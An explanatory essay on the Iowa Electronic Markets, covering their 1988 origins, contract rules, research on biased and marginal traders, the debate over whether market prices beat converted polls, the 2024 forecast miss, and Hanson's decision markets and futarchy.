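# The Iowa Electronic Markets' influence on prediction markets and forecasting research

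## How the Iowa market worked and why its founders thought it forecast well

The University of Iowa's business school runs the Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), a small exchange where people use real money to trade contracts whose payoffs depend on future events, chiefly elections. It opened in 1988 as the Iowa Political Stock Market. Economists now call such an exchange a prediction market when people run it or read its prices for forecasts. The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2012) observe that advocates of prediction markets in other fields usually argue from the success of election markets such as Iowa's.

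The idea for the market came from a polling failure in late March 1988, when Jesse Jackson took 55 percent of the vote in Michigan's Democratic caucuses, a result the polls had not foreshadowed. According to Scientific American's *When Markets Beat the Polls* (2008), three Iowa economists, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, were grumbling about this over beer when they began to wonder whether a market would have done better. Local accounts say a political scientist was there too, and one did co-author the main paper on the first market with them. The dean of the business school was delighted with the idea. Neumann recalled that the dean of arts and sciences, a political scientist, expected at best "a shadow of the polls".

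University lawyers worried about gambling and securities law, so the founders used an Iowa provision that allows betting pools among employees and admitted only members of the university. Trading began on June 1. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) reports that 192 people enrolled and put in a total of $4,967. On the eve of the election, prices implied 53.2 percent of the vote for George H. W. Bush and 45.2 percent for Michael Dukakis. Bush received 53.2 percent and Dukakis 45.4. Counting only votes for the two men, prices implied a Bush lead of 8.1 points, and he won by 7.9. None of the six major final polls came as close.

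### What was already known

Betting on American elections is much older than the Iowa market. Scientific American describes it as ubiquitous in the early twentieth century, both on informal exchanges and between individuals. The economic historians Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf have shown that betting markets before scientific polling had a strong record of accuracy. Forsythe and colleagues list related markets in 1988 at Rochester, Caltech, Princeton, the Wharton School and the Brookings Institution, and claim only that Iowa's appeared to be the first run strictly for research.

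The theory also predated the market. Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, and by the 1980s economists were testing this in the laboratory. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1988) gave traders partial clues about what a security would pay. If the true state was Z, for example, half of the traders learned that it was not X and the other half that it was not Y. The traders' clues identified the state only when combined, and the experiments tested whether the price would come to reflect it. It did in the series where traders could trade a complete set of securities, each paying out in only one state, and in the series where all traders had the same preferences. It did not in a third series, although standard theory gave the same prediction for all three.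 Plott and Sunder had circulated these results in a working paper in January 1983, five years before the Iowa market opened.

Laboratory experiments had already found that markets can pool information. The Iowa founders tested the idea outside the laboratory, on an event where nobody knew the answer and traders found their own information. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues later failed to replicate the laboratory result under the original conditions. They found pooling under a modified design, but concluded that it is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances.

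### The rules of trading

Contracts enter the market only in bundles called unit portfolios, each containing one of every contract in a given market. Traders buy a bundle from the exchange at its fixed total payoff, which was $2.50 in 1988 and has usually been $1 since, and can sell it back at the same price at any time. The exchange therefore pays out exactly what it takes in, whoever wins. It charges no fees.

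A trader can split a bundle and sell the pieces. Trading runs around the clock through a continuous double auction, in which traders post bids to buy and offers to sell, each with a price and a quantity. The computer ranks bids from highest to lowest and offers from lowest to highest, with older orders first when prices are equal, and a trade occurs as soon as a bid and an offer meet. Traders can also accept the best standing price to trade immediately. Everyone sees the best bid, the best offer and the last price, but not the other orders. Investments have typically been capped at $500 per trader and average less than $50, according to Berg, Forsythe and colleagues in *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research*.

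The two main kinds of contract are vote-share and winner-takes-all. A vote-share contract pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so it pays 53 cents if the candidate gets 53 percent. A winner-takes-all contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and observers read its price as a probability. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, give the example of a contract on John Kerry that cost 39 cents in October 2004, which implied a 39 percent chance of beating George W. Bush. The two prices can differ widely for the same candidate. Murphy (2024), in *Iowa Electronic Markets provide foresight on elections, valuable education to students*, reported that in one week of October 2024 the Democratic vote-share contract was at 55 cents and the contract on a Democratic win in the popular vote was at 87 cents. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, lost the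 popular vote. The founders chose vote-share contracts for 1988 because their prices forecast the margin as well as the winner. They also feared that in a one-sided race winner-takes-all prices would settle near zero or $1 and traders would lose interest.

Suppose that two candidates, A and B, share the whole vote, that A's vote-share contract trades at 52 cents and B's at 48, and that a trader expects A to get 55 percent. She buys a bundle of one A and one B contract from the exchange for $1 and sells the B contract for 48 cents, which leaves her with the A contract at a net cost of 52 cents. If A takes 54 percent of the vote, the exchange pays her 54 cents and she makes 2 cents. The trader who bought her B contract for 48 cents receives 46 and loses 2. The exchange takes in $1 and pays out $1. If A takes only 50 percent, she loses 2 cents and the other trader gains 2. Traders can also use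 this method to bet against B without borrowing a B contract to sell, which the rules forbid.

### Why a price can stand for an expected vote share

A vote-share contract pays $1 times the candidate's share of the vote. If traders expect a share of 54 percent on average and the contract costs 50 cents, they expect to profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up until it reaches 54 cents.

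In most financial markets, a risky share sells for less than its expected payoff because investors want a reward for bearing the risk. Berg and colleagues explain why the price of an election contract should not understate the vote share in this way, even though the contract is risky. Every contract came out of a bundle, and a complete set always pays exactly $1, so the traders' combined holdings carry no risk. Anyone who wants safety can hold whole bundles. In standard theory, an asset earns a premium only for risk that investors as a group cannot avoid, so these contracts should earn none. A bundle bought for $1 and redeemed for $1 earns nothing, so each contract in it must also have an expected return of zero, which means that its price equals its expected payoff.

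This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that traders broadly agree on the odds and have no larger stake in the result. The second assumption is plausible when people invest $25, but the first is less so, since disagreement is a large part of why people trade. Scientific American reports an objection from the econometrician Charles Manski, who modelled winner-takes-all traders with differing beliefs. He found that when the price is 50 cents, the traders' average estimate of the probability could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. If each trader stakes a fixed sum, the price shows how the money divides between the two sides but not how far each side's beliefs are from the price. Two later papers added risk aversion to the model and found that the price was again close to the average belief. Manski was not persuaded that their models covered how real markets operate.

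Limited budgets might also push the prices of cheap contracts too high. With $10, a trader can buy 100 contracts at 10 cents, but a trader who thinks they are overpriced can sell only 11, because each sale requires a $1 bundle. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, looked for this bias in the final prices of 106 contracts from 20 markets and did not find it.

### Biased traders and marginal traders

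The founders still had to explain how the price could be right when so many of the traders were wrong. The 1988 traders were mostly male, white and well educated, and many were business students. Of these traders, 46 percent called themselves Republicans, compared with 31 percent in a national poll taken the same week. An unrepresentative group need not forecast badly, since traders earn money by judging how others will vote. But the researchers could check whether traders let their own preferences influence their trades, because the exchange had recorded every order under a trader code and the researchers had surveyed the traders repeatedly.

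Traders in the 1988 presidential market tended to buy contracts on the candidate they supported. On an average active day, Bush supporters as a group bought 1.12 more Bush contracts than they sold and sold 2.26 more Dukakis contracts than they bought, while Dukakis supporters did the reverse. After the third debate, 78 percent of Bush's supporters thought he had won it, against 20 percent of Dukakis's supporters. Traders also acted on their opinions of the debates. In the two days after the first debate, those who thought Bush had won raised the Bush share of their major-candidate holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.0. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross found similar partisanship in a 1993 market on the Canadian House of Commons, where supporters of the New Democratic Party held more than three times the market's average proportion of that party's contracts.

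Forsythe and colleagues considered three explanations for why such traders produced an accurate price. They rejected luck, because six of the seven election markets they had run since then had also forecast well. They also rejected the possibility that the traders happened to mirror the electorate, because Bush's supporters made up only 46.7 percent of traders by election day and held 49.7 percent of the market's value, both well short of Bush's vote. The remaining explanation was the marginal trader, whose orders sit at or near the best price and who therefore sets the market price. The average trader's bias would not distort that price if a less biased minority was ready to buy from one camp and sell to the other.

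The researchers counted as marginal any trader who, on at least three days in the last three weeks of the campaign, either had an order within two cents of the closing price or had an order that another trader accepted. Twenty-two traders qualified, all of them men. The researchers excluded one more who had sold everything to buy worthless Jackson contracts to "send a message to Jesse". The marginal traders had invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for the others, and their median return was 9.6 percent, compared with zero. Partisans among the other 170 traders bought significantly more of their own candidate's contracts, but the difference was not statistically significant among the marginal traders.

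That last result is weaker than it sounds. The partisan gap in Bush contracts was much smaller among marginal traders than among ordinary ones, at 0.59 contracts a day against 2.67. In Dukakis contracts it was only slightly smaller, at 2.47 against 2.95. The main difference there was a wider margin of error, because there were only 22 marginal traders. The data are consistent with unbiased marginal traders but don't rule out a fair amount of bias.

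Oliven and Rietz (2004), in *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*, used a cleaner measure of traders' mistakes, which does not depend on their politics. Because of the bundles, there are always two ways to make the same trade. In the 1992 market, a trader who wanted to sell a Bush contract might find a bid of 50 cents. If someone was offering a Clinton contract at 40 cents, the trader could instead buy it, return the pair to the exchange for $1, and net 60 cents. Taking the 50 cents is a mistake whatever the trader believes about the election. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross report figures from an earlier version of the study, in which traders who accepted a standing price made such mistakes in 34.4 percent of their orders, compared with 5.8 percent for traders who posted a new best price. The market had 1,102 participants, and those who set prices tended to be more experienced and better educated.

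The difference is large and fits the founders' account, but it does not show that careful traders made the forecast accurate. People chose their own roles, so no one can say what the price would have been without the price setters. The 1988 definition is also partly circular, since it picks out people whose orders were close to a price that turned out to be right. Avoiding the mistakes that Oliven and Rietz counted keeps the prices of a bundle adding up to $1, but those prices can still give a wrong forecast of the election. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross concede that, for the field data, "we have no direct test of this conjecture".

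Their own laboratory session lends some support to a rival explanation, that traders' opposite wishes largely cancel without any need for a clear-headed minority. Ten traders dealt in Blue and Green certificates, one of which would pay out after a random draw with known odds. In some periods the experimenters promised every trader a $2 prize if a particular colour came up. Wishful thinking then moved the market as a whole, and the price of the favoured colour rose in nine cases out of ten. But averaged over periods with a Blue prize, a Green prize and no prize, Blue's share of the combined price was 34.6 percent, almost the same as the 34.0 percent in periods without a prize. In 1988 the two camps were nearly equal in number, so their wishes could have roughly cancelled even though the traders did not mirror the electorate.

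James Surowiecki, who wrote *The Wisdom of Crowds*, doubts that marginal traders exist, because he thinks no subgroup has enough money to sway prices as the hypothesis requires. His objection seems too strong for a market as small as the first one, where the 22 marginal traders had supplied about a quarter of the funds. Still, the hypothesis became more influential than the evidence for it justified. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) wrote in *Prediction Markets* that an efficient market requires only that rational traders be behind the marginal trade, not that every participant be rational.

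## The claim that markets beat polls, and how it has held up

Wolfers and Zitzewitz based the political part of their 2004 survey paper on Iowa's record. They reported that over the four presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, Iowa prices in the last week of the campaign missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. The market's error shrank as the election approached.

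This compares a week of prices with one company's poll, and a single poll has more sampling error than an average of several. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also thought that beating a mechanical reading of the polls might not be very impressive, and that independent analysts would be a more relevant benchmark.

They gave three reasons why a market might forecast well. Traders can profit by finding out more than others know, they have an incentive to trade on what they really believe, and the market automatically combines conflicting opinions into a price. Research had barely begun to separate these effects. They added that no combination of polls and other information could improve on the price in a truly efficient market. They doubted that any prediction market was that efficient, but critics later judged the Iowa markets by this standard.

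The survey also described where markets do badly. People overvalue small chances, as in July 2003, when Tradesports, an offshore betting exchange, priced the chance that the S&P 500 share index would end the year below 600 at 5 to 8 percent, while prices on the Chicago options market implied about 1 percent. Market prices also can't reflect information that nobody has, and prices on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were as misleading as general opinion. Where insiders know much more than everyone else, as with the next Supreme Court retirement, hardly anyone trades. Even careful wording can fail to anticipate events. Iowa ran a market in 1994 on how many Senate seats each party would win, and the day after the election Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama switched from the Democrats to the Republicans.

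### Iowa's place in the literature

The survey's favourable findings were repeated more widely than its warnings. In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) collected versions of the claim that markets beat polls from economics, political science and law, including the law professor Cass Sunstein's statement that Iowa's judgments were "far better than professional polling organizations".

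*Prediction Markets: An Extended Literature Review* (Tziralis and Tatsiopoulos, 2007) found 155 works on prediction markets from 1990 to 2006. Of the 72 it classed as mainly about applications, 16 were studies of Iowa and 21 covered political markets elsewhere. Founders or directors of the Iowa market wrote or co-wrote at least ten of the 16 Iowa studies, so much of the evidence came from the people who ran it. The field then grew quickly, and *Prediction Markets – A literature review 2014* (Horn, Ivens and colleagues, 2014) counted 304 articles from 2007 to 2013. Klingert's *The Structure of Prediction Market Research* analysed more than 18,000 citations and identified four main clusters of research. Two of these were election forecasting and manipulation, and Iowa had supplied early data on both.

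Press coverage of the Iowa Electronic Markets also grew. In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) searched a news database for mentions of the markets in the ten months before each election and found 27 in 2000 and 100 in 2004. Adding Tradesports and its political subsidiary Intrade to the search raised the 2004 count to 237, so more than half of that coverage mentioned the commercial exchange and not Iowa.

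### The Iowa team's own tests

In their review of the first dozen years, Berg and colleagues compared election-eve prices with results in 49 markets covering 41 elections in 13 countries. In the United States, prices were more accurate for presidential elections than for congressional, state and local ones. They were also more accurate where trading was heavier near the election and where there were fewer contracts. In the 15 national elections where the researchers could compare prices with polls from the final week, the market was closer to the result in nine. Its average error on election eve was 1.49 points, against 1.91 for the polls.

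The market's nine wins out of 15 are weak evidence by themselves. If markets and polls were equally accurate, the market would win at least nine of 15 about 30 percent of the time. The market's lower average error also comes in large part from a few elections, such as the U.S. elections of 1988 and 1992, in which it did far better than the polls. In most of the others, it did about as well as the average poll.

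The market did worst against the polls in the 1996 presidential election. Prices moved away from the eventual result in the last days and closed on election eve further from it than at any time since March. Berg and colleagues suspect that a large inflow of cash from new traders caused this. But for most of that campaign, prices had been much closer to the result than the polls were, and the Iowa team argued that the market was especially valuable for forecasting months ahead.

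Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, tested the claim on 964 national polls from the five campaigns between 1988 and 2004. They paired each poll with the midnight price on its last day of interviewing, before traders could have seen the poll's results. The price was closer than the poll to the final split between the two main candidates in 709 cases, or 74 percent, with ties counted in the poll's favor. The average error was 1.82 points for prices and 3.37 for polls. Prices did best between 66 and 100 days before the election, when they were closer in 84 percent of comparisons. Most of the party conventions fell in that period. Polls tend to jump during a convention and drop back afterwards, and prices did not show the same swings.

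The market also beat an average of the last five polls in 71 percent of comparisons, so noise in individual polls can't account for its advantage. But in 2004, when polls were most plentiful, the five-poll average beat the market in the final month. The effective sample is also smaller than 964 comparisons, because they cover only five independent elections and all the polls in one campaign are compared with the same result.

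### Turning a poll into a forecast

Erikson and Wlezien accept the Iowa team's figures but reject the comparison, because a market price forecasts the election-day vote while a poll records how people would vote now, and early leads usually shrink. If an incumbent leads by 60 to 40 in May and the market puts the final share at 55 percent, the market will probably be closer, but so would a forecast by anyone who knew that early leads shrink. A fair test would compare the price with the result that has usually followed such a poll.

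To work this out, Erikson and Wlezien gathered nearly all national presidential polls since 1952. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they fitted a line to the earlier elections:

V = α + βP

P is the incumbent party's share of two-party support in the latest poll, minus 50. V is its share of the two-party vote on election day, minus 50. The slope β is the fraction of a poll lead that remains on election day. In the equations for 2004, it rose from below 0.4 at 200 days before the election to about 0.8 at the end of the campaign. The constant α corrects for the tendency of polls to understate the incumbent party's support, especially in summer. If β is 0.4 and α is zero, a poll showing 60 percent support gives P = 10 and V = 4, which is a forecast of 54 percent. The forecasts for each election used only data from previous elections, so traders at the time could have made the same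 calculation. They also allowed two days for each poll to reach the public.

The table gives the average daily error in percentage points.

| Election | Iowa vote-share price | Latest poll, as reported | Latest poll, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

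The market price easily beat the polls as reported, but the converted poll was closer to the result than the price on 55 percent of days. When Erikson and Wlezien averaged the converted polls over a week, their error fell to 1.7 points and they beat the market in every election except 2000. The market did worst relative to the polls early in the campaign, when any insight into coming events should have helped traders most.

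Much of the market's deficit comes from its first two elections. In 1992, George H. W. Bush's price was too high until the last days. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that shrewd traders may have trusted an economic model that had an excellent record and predicted he would win 56 percent of the two-party vote. In the three later elections, the market price was slightly closer to the result than the latest converted poll, with an average error of 0.9 points compared with 1.2 for the poll. Erikson and Wlezien acknowledge some sign that the market was improving.

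They also tested whether prices held information that the polls lacked. If a bookmaker had taken even bets on whether the incumbent party's vote would be above or below the converted poll, a bettor who always followed the Iowa price would have won 58 percent of the time against the latest poll, but only 52 percent against the weekly average. Most of the price's advantage therefore came from avoiding the errors of occasional stray polls.

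In the winner-takes-all market, the polls beat prices by a much wider margin. Erikson and Wlezien used the size of past errors to turn each converted poll into a probability of victory. From 1992 to 2004, this probability was closer to the outcome than the market price was on 87 percent of days. In 1996, for example, the polls implied that Bill Clinton was almost certain to win, but prices did not imply the same until very late. More than 90 days before an election, prices stayed near even odds no matter how clearly the polls favored one candidate.

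The 87 percent figure is not decisive, because the measure favours whichever forecast gives the eventual winner a higher probability. If a candidate priced at 70 cents wins, a higher forecast scores better, even if the price was correct because such candidates lose three times in ten. Four elections are too few to show whether the higher probabilities based on polls were justified or lucky.

### Replies to the criticism

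Erikson and Wlezien also applied a similar discount to the vote-share prices, so that they were not correcting only the polls. They estimated the discount for each election from the other four, and the converted polls still did better than the discounted prices on 64 percent of days.

Berg, Nelson and Rietz cited Erikson and Wlezien's forthcoming paper as one way to adjust polls, but used raw polls because forecasters disagree about the best adjustment and the public sees polls without any. They also wanted evidence that would apply to questions without a long polling history, where nobody could estimate an adjustment. This is a reasonable case for using markets on new questions, but it does not answer the charge that Iowa prices added little to the polls. Iowa is also a poor test of how markets do without polls, because its traders could read the polls.

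Older betting markets provide a better test. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, compared the final odds with the vote in 14 presidential elections from 1880 to 1932, before scientific polling, and found a correlation of 0.96. For the 16 elections from 1936 to 2008, only three of which used Iowa prices, the correlation was 0.65, and final prices added nothing to a forecast based on the last week's polls. The early record supports the Iowa team's broader argument, since bettors evidently pooled political knowledge well when they had no polls.

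Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, objected that Erikson and Wlezien had treated a correctable bias as a failure of markets. Because traders overpay for longshots, a favourite with a 95 percent chance may trade at only 85 cents. Rothschild took 74 presidential and Senate races at state level in 2008 and corrected both sides. For the polls, he used a smoother version of Erikson and Wlezien's method. For the prices, he used a formula that other researchers had estimated from earlier presidential markets:

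probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula leaves a price of 50 cents unchanged and moves all others further from 50, so that 85 cents becomes about 95.5 percent. Uncorrected prices were slightly less accurate than the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that adjusted and combined polls. The corrected prices were more accurate than corrected polls, especially early in the campaign and in races that were still uncertain.

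Rothschild's result is good evidence that prices can contain information that polls lack. But the prices came from Intrade, which had no $500 limit, and from a single election year in which national swings affected many races at once. The correction may not suit Iowa either, because Rothschild attributes the bias partly to trading fees, which Iowa does not charge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported in 2006 that Iowa traders also overpaid for unlikely outcomes, but mainly for contracts priced between 20 and 30 cents. In American horse racing, overpayment was greatest below 5 cents.

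### Attempts to move the price

A small market might also be easy to manipulate. The economist Koleman Strumpf tested this by placing random $500 trades on the Iowa markets. Because these trades carried no information about the election, any effect on the price came from the trades themselves. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the effect was only temporary. Among the known manipulation attempts that largely failed, they include one in which supporters of the presidential candidate Pat Buchanan reportedly tried to bid up his Iowa price.

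In the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013), two of the market's directors, Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz, say the $500 account limit and the bundles make manipulation difficult. If a manipulator pushes up one candidate's price and the others do not fall, traders can buy bundles for $1, sell the contracts separately for more than $1 in total, and drive the price back down. In 2000, traders had invested $210,633 in the Iowa presidential markets, so a full $500 account was about a quarter of one percent of the money.

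Strumpf's trades show that the price recovered from small, uninformed shocks when enough other traders were watching. They do not show whether the price would resist a group with many accounts, or whether a market with few active traders would recover as well.

### The 2024 election

Before the vote, Gruca and Rietz (2024) reported forecasts from both kinds of Iowa contract in *Iowa Electronic Markets*. On September 29, vote-share prices implied that the Democrats would win the two-party vote by 9 points, 54.5 percent to 45.5 percent. Winner-takes-all prices implied an 85.7 percent chance that the Democrats would win the popular vote. Gruca and Rietz also combined the bids and offers in the two markets into a single forecast, with a smaller Democratic lead of 6 to 7 points and an 87 percent chance of victory. They stressed that a Republican win remained possible.

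Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, and Kamala Harris received a little over 49 percent of the two-party vote. The vote-share price was too high by more than 5 points. That is about twice the market's average error for forecasts made more than 100 days before the elections of 1988 to 2004, even though this forecast came only five weeks before the vote. The New York Times polling average at the time had Harris ahead by 49 to 46, or 51.6 percent of the two-party total, which was too high by a little over 2 points.

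Converting the polls would not have helped in this case. Rothschild cites a line that the political scientist James Campbell fitted to early September polls from 1952 to 1996, which allows for a late recovery by the incumbent party. Using it would have raised Harris's 51.6 percent to about 52.5, which was still closer to the result than the Iowa price.

The winner-takes-all price is harder to judge, since an event with an 85.7 percent chance should fail to happen about one time in seven. On the same date in 2016 and 2020, prices implied a 72.7 percent chance for Hillary Clinton and a 71.8 percent chance for Joe Biden, and both won the popular vote. In 2024 the implied chance was higher, at 85.7 percent, but the favorite lost the popular vote. Rothschild's correction would have increased the error by raising that figure to about 96 percent.

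Prices had implied a comfortable Democratic lead for most of the campaign, except for a dip after Biden's debate with Trump in June, while the polls showed a close race. Erikson and Wlezien had described the same pattern in earlier elections, in which traders held persistent beliefs that contradicted the polls and were often wrong. They found that prices usually moved into line with the polls in the last month of the campaign. But in the October week that Murphy reported, both Democratic contracts were still priced about as high as in late September.

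Thin trading probably contributed. By September 29, the 2024 vote-share market had been open for 499 days, and traders had exchanged only 3,772 contracts for $1,949. The corresponding market in 2004 had a volume of $46,237. The $500 limit on a trader's account was equal to about a quarter of the 2024 volume.

On August 28, according to Gruca and Rietz, a single trader placed large bids for the Democratic contract, up to 10 cents above the market price. Other traders quickly sold to this bidder, and the bids and offers recovered. But so few trades followed that the last recorded prices stayed out of date for some time, and a forecast based on them overstated the Democratic lead. The combined forecast, which used the current bids and offers, put the lead at a more plausible 4 to 5 points.

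But thin trading can't be the whole explanation. Traders in the winner-takes-all market had exchanged 41,971 contracts for $21,111, more than ten times as much, and they also strongly favoured the candidate who lost the popular vote.

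## Markets meant to guide decisions: Hanson's proposals and company markets

Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, wanted markets to guide decisions, such as whom a party should nominate or which policy a government should adopt. A forecast of who will win an election does not answer those questions. He began with science, arguing in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) that universities reward people for being popular and telling a good story more than for being right. He proposed betting markets, which he called idea futures, on disputed scientific questions, and wanted journalists and officials to treat the odds as the current expert consensus.

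The contracts are winner-takes-all coupons, which a bank sells in pairs, much as Iowa sells its bundles. If a $10 coupon on a claim trades at $3.20, the consensus probability of the claim is 32 percent. Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930. In an idea futures market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds of one to four, in effect claiming at least a 20 percent chance of being right. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or risk money to push it down. Funders could subsidize a market on a question that interested them, such as the mass of the neutrino, and a laboratory could pay for an experiment by trading on the result before announcing it.

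Elections produce an official result on a known date, but a scientific dispute may last decades and then need a judge. Hanson suggested paying judges out of the stakes, with a lottery for markets too small to cover the fee. Suppose a market holds $10, a judge costs $5, and the rules cap the fee at 10 percent of the stakes. Hiring the judge would require stakes of $50, so the $10 goes into a lottery with a $50 prize. If the lottery pays out, there is enough to hire the judge. If it doesn't, the coupons are worthless and no verdict is needed. Hanson conceded that traders have less reason to correct a wrong price when the answer is decades away.

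### Whether Iowa inspired Hanson

In *Idea Futures*, Hanson dates his idea to the fall of 1988, a few months after the Iowa market opened, so the market could have influenced it. But the 1990 paper credits conversations with friends, most of them connected with the hypertext company Xanadu, and names Eric Drexler, Mark Miller and Phil Salin as particularly influential. Its historical model is a challenge from about 1651, in which chemical physicians offered to split several hundred patients by lot with the orthodox physicians and bet on which group of physicians would have fewer funerals.

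Hanson uses Iowa in the paper only as evidence. He cites the Iowa team's working paper of April 1990 twice, first to show that people already trade such contracts, mostly in MBA teaching, and later as an example of research that might make his proposal more acceptable. He cited the team again in 1995, when he proposed a laboratory comparison of markets with peer review. But he had written a version of his proposal by March 1989, more than a year before the working paper. The similarity between his coupons and Iowa's bundles does not show that he borrowed the idea, since he cites a finance textbook for dividing an asset into parts that each pay in one possible world. His own texts therefore suggest that he developed his proposal independently and later found Iowa a useful precedent.

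By 1996 Hanson was also using Iowa as a contrast. In *Policy Markets*, he counted it among the few markets built mainly to produce information, but complained that its traders bet on who would be elected and not on what would happen afterward.

### Conditional prices in 2004

Hanson proposed called-off bets as a remedy. For example, traders bet on whether the United States will go to war, and get their money back if Bill Clinton is not re-elected. The odds estimate the chance of war if Clinton wins. A second market, which refunds its traders if Clinton wins, estimates the chance of war if someone else wins. The difference between the two estimates shows voters how much more or less likely traders think war is if Clinton wins. Hanson later called markets of this kind decision markets.

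Iowa ran something close to one before the 2004 presidential election. Each contract covered one possible Democratic nominee and one of the two major parties. If that person won the nomination, the contract paid a cent for each percentage point of the two-party vote that the party received; otherwise it paid nothing. Wolfers and Zitzewitz list the closing prices on January 29, 2004, for contracts on John Kerry, John Edwards, Howard Dean and Wesley Clark. The last two columns below are calculated from those prices.

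| Possible nominee | Democratic vote contract | Republican vote contract | Implied chance of nomination | Expected Democratic share if nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry | 34.4¢ | 34.2¢ | 68.6% | 50.1% |
| Edwards | 8.2¢ | 6.6¢ | 14.8% | 55.4% |
| Dean | 4.0¢ | 4.7¢ | 8.7% | 46.0% |
| Clark | 2.1¢ | 2.5¢ | 4.6% | 45.7% |

The two parties' shares add up to 100 percent, so a trader who held both Edwards contracts would receive $1 if the party nominated him and nothing if it did not. The pair cost 8.2 + 6.6 = 14.8 cents, which implied a 14.8 percent chance of nomination. The Democratic contract's price is that chance multiplied by his expected share of the vote if nominated, so his expected share was 8.2 / 14.8, or 55.4 percent. For Kerry, the pair cost 34.4 + 34.2 = 68.6 cents, and his expected share was 34.4 / 68.6, or 50.1 percent. A convention delegate who took these figures at face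 value and wanted only to win would have voted for Edwards.

The party nominated Kerry, who received a little under 49 percent of the two-party vote. Every Edwards contract expired worthless, so the election could not show whether the 55.4 percent estimate for him was right. Decision markets generally have this problem, because nobody observes the results of the options not chosen. The Edwards estimate was also sensitive to small price changes because his contracts traded at such low prices. If one had been half a cent higher and the other half a cent lower, his expected share would have moved by more than three points, compared with less than one point for Kerry.

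### The selection objection

A more serious difficulty is that the prices could have been exactly right and still have led to a bad choice of nominee. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that the situations in which Edwards wins the nomination are not a random sample. Traders may have expected him to win it only if Southern Democrats became unusually energized, which would also help him in November. Or he might overcome Kerry's lead only by proving to be an extraordinarily able politician. He might also be thin-skinned and drop out if the party's chances looked poor, and so be the nominee only in a good year for Democrats.

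To illustrate with invented numbers how much this could matter, suppose traders think there is a one in five chance that Edwards is exceptionally gifted. If he is, he has a 50 percent chance of the nomination and would get 58 percent of the vote. If he isn't, he has a 6 percent chance of the nomination and would get 50 percent of the vote. His overall chance of nomination is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.148, and his Democratic contract is worth 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.048 × 0.5 = 0.082, or 8.2 cents. These match the prices that Iowa's traders actually paid. But delegates who chose Edwards without waiting to find out how gifted he was should expect him to get 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × 50 = 51.6 percent of the vote, which would eliminate most of his apparent advantage over Kerry.

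Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest adding contracts on whatever drives the selection, such as whether a candidate drops out early. They doubt this can fully solve the problem, because traits like ability are hard to define in a contract that people would want to trade. They also warn that people have more reason to manipulate a market once it is used to make decisions, so the failure of past attempts to move election prices is only limited reassurance.

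### Futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use such prices to decide which policies become law. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Speculators would trade assets that pay in proportion to measured welfare. Each proposed policy would have two markets, one whose trades are canceled if the policy is not adopted and another whose trades are canceled if it is. If market prices clearly indicated that the policy would raise expected national welfare, it would become law. Hanson's first version, from September 2000, called the measure "GDP+" and did not require the indication to be clear.

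The proposal assumes that democracies fail mainly because they do not gather available information, that speculative markets gather it better than any other known institution, and that people can tell afterwards which nations have done well. The Iowa markets provide evidence for the second assumption. In the 2007 text, Hanson reports that betting markets beat national polls 451 times out of 596 in predicting presidential elections, and he uses the Iowa studies of biased traders to explain how a market can be more accurate than the people trading in it. He also cites orange juice futures that improved on official weather forecasts, and Oscar markets that beat newspaper columnists.

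The poll comparison is open to Erikson and Wlezien's objection that nobody had converted the polls into forecasts. It also says little about futarchy, which needs prices that predict the effect of a choice, because Iowa's record only shows how well traders predict events that will happen whatever they think.

Part of Hanson's answer to the selection problem is that economists already recommend policies because statistical studies link them to higher GDP, so they should be willing to accept similar advice from a market. This is a fair reply to economists who trust such studies uncritically. But a careful economist would try to correct for selection before recommending a policy, and a market price does not include that correction.

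Futarchy removes one source of the bias. In 2004, primary voters could act on things they saw in Edwards that the January prices did not yet reflect, whereas under futarchy decisions follow the market price. In 2025 a blogger who writes as Dynomight argued that this is not enough. A bet on a policy counts only if the price ends up high enough for adoption, which is more likely if other traders know something good about the policy. A trader can therefore reasonably bid more than her own estimate of the policy's effect, and a policy with uncertain effects can end up with a higher price than a better one. Hanson replied that the flaw is minor. In his view, it largely disappears if the best-informed people can trade before the decision and a small share of decisions are made at random.

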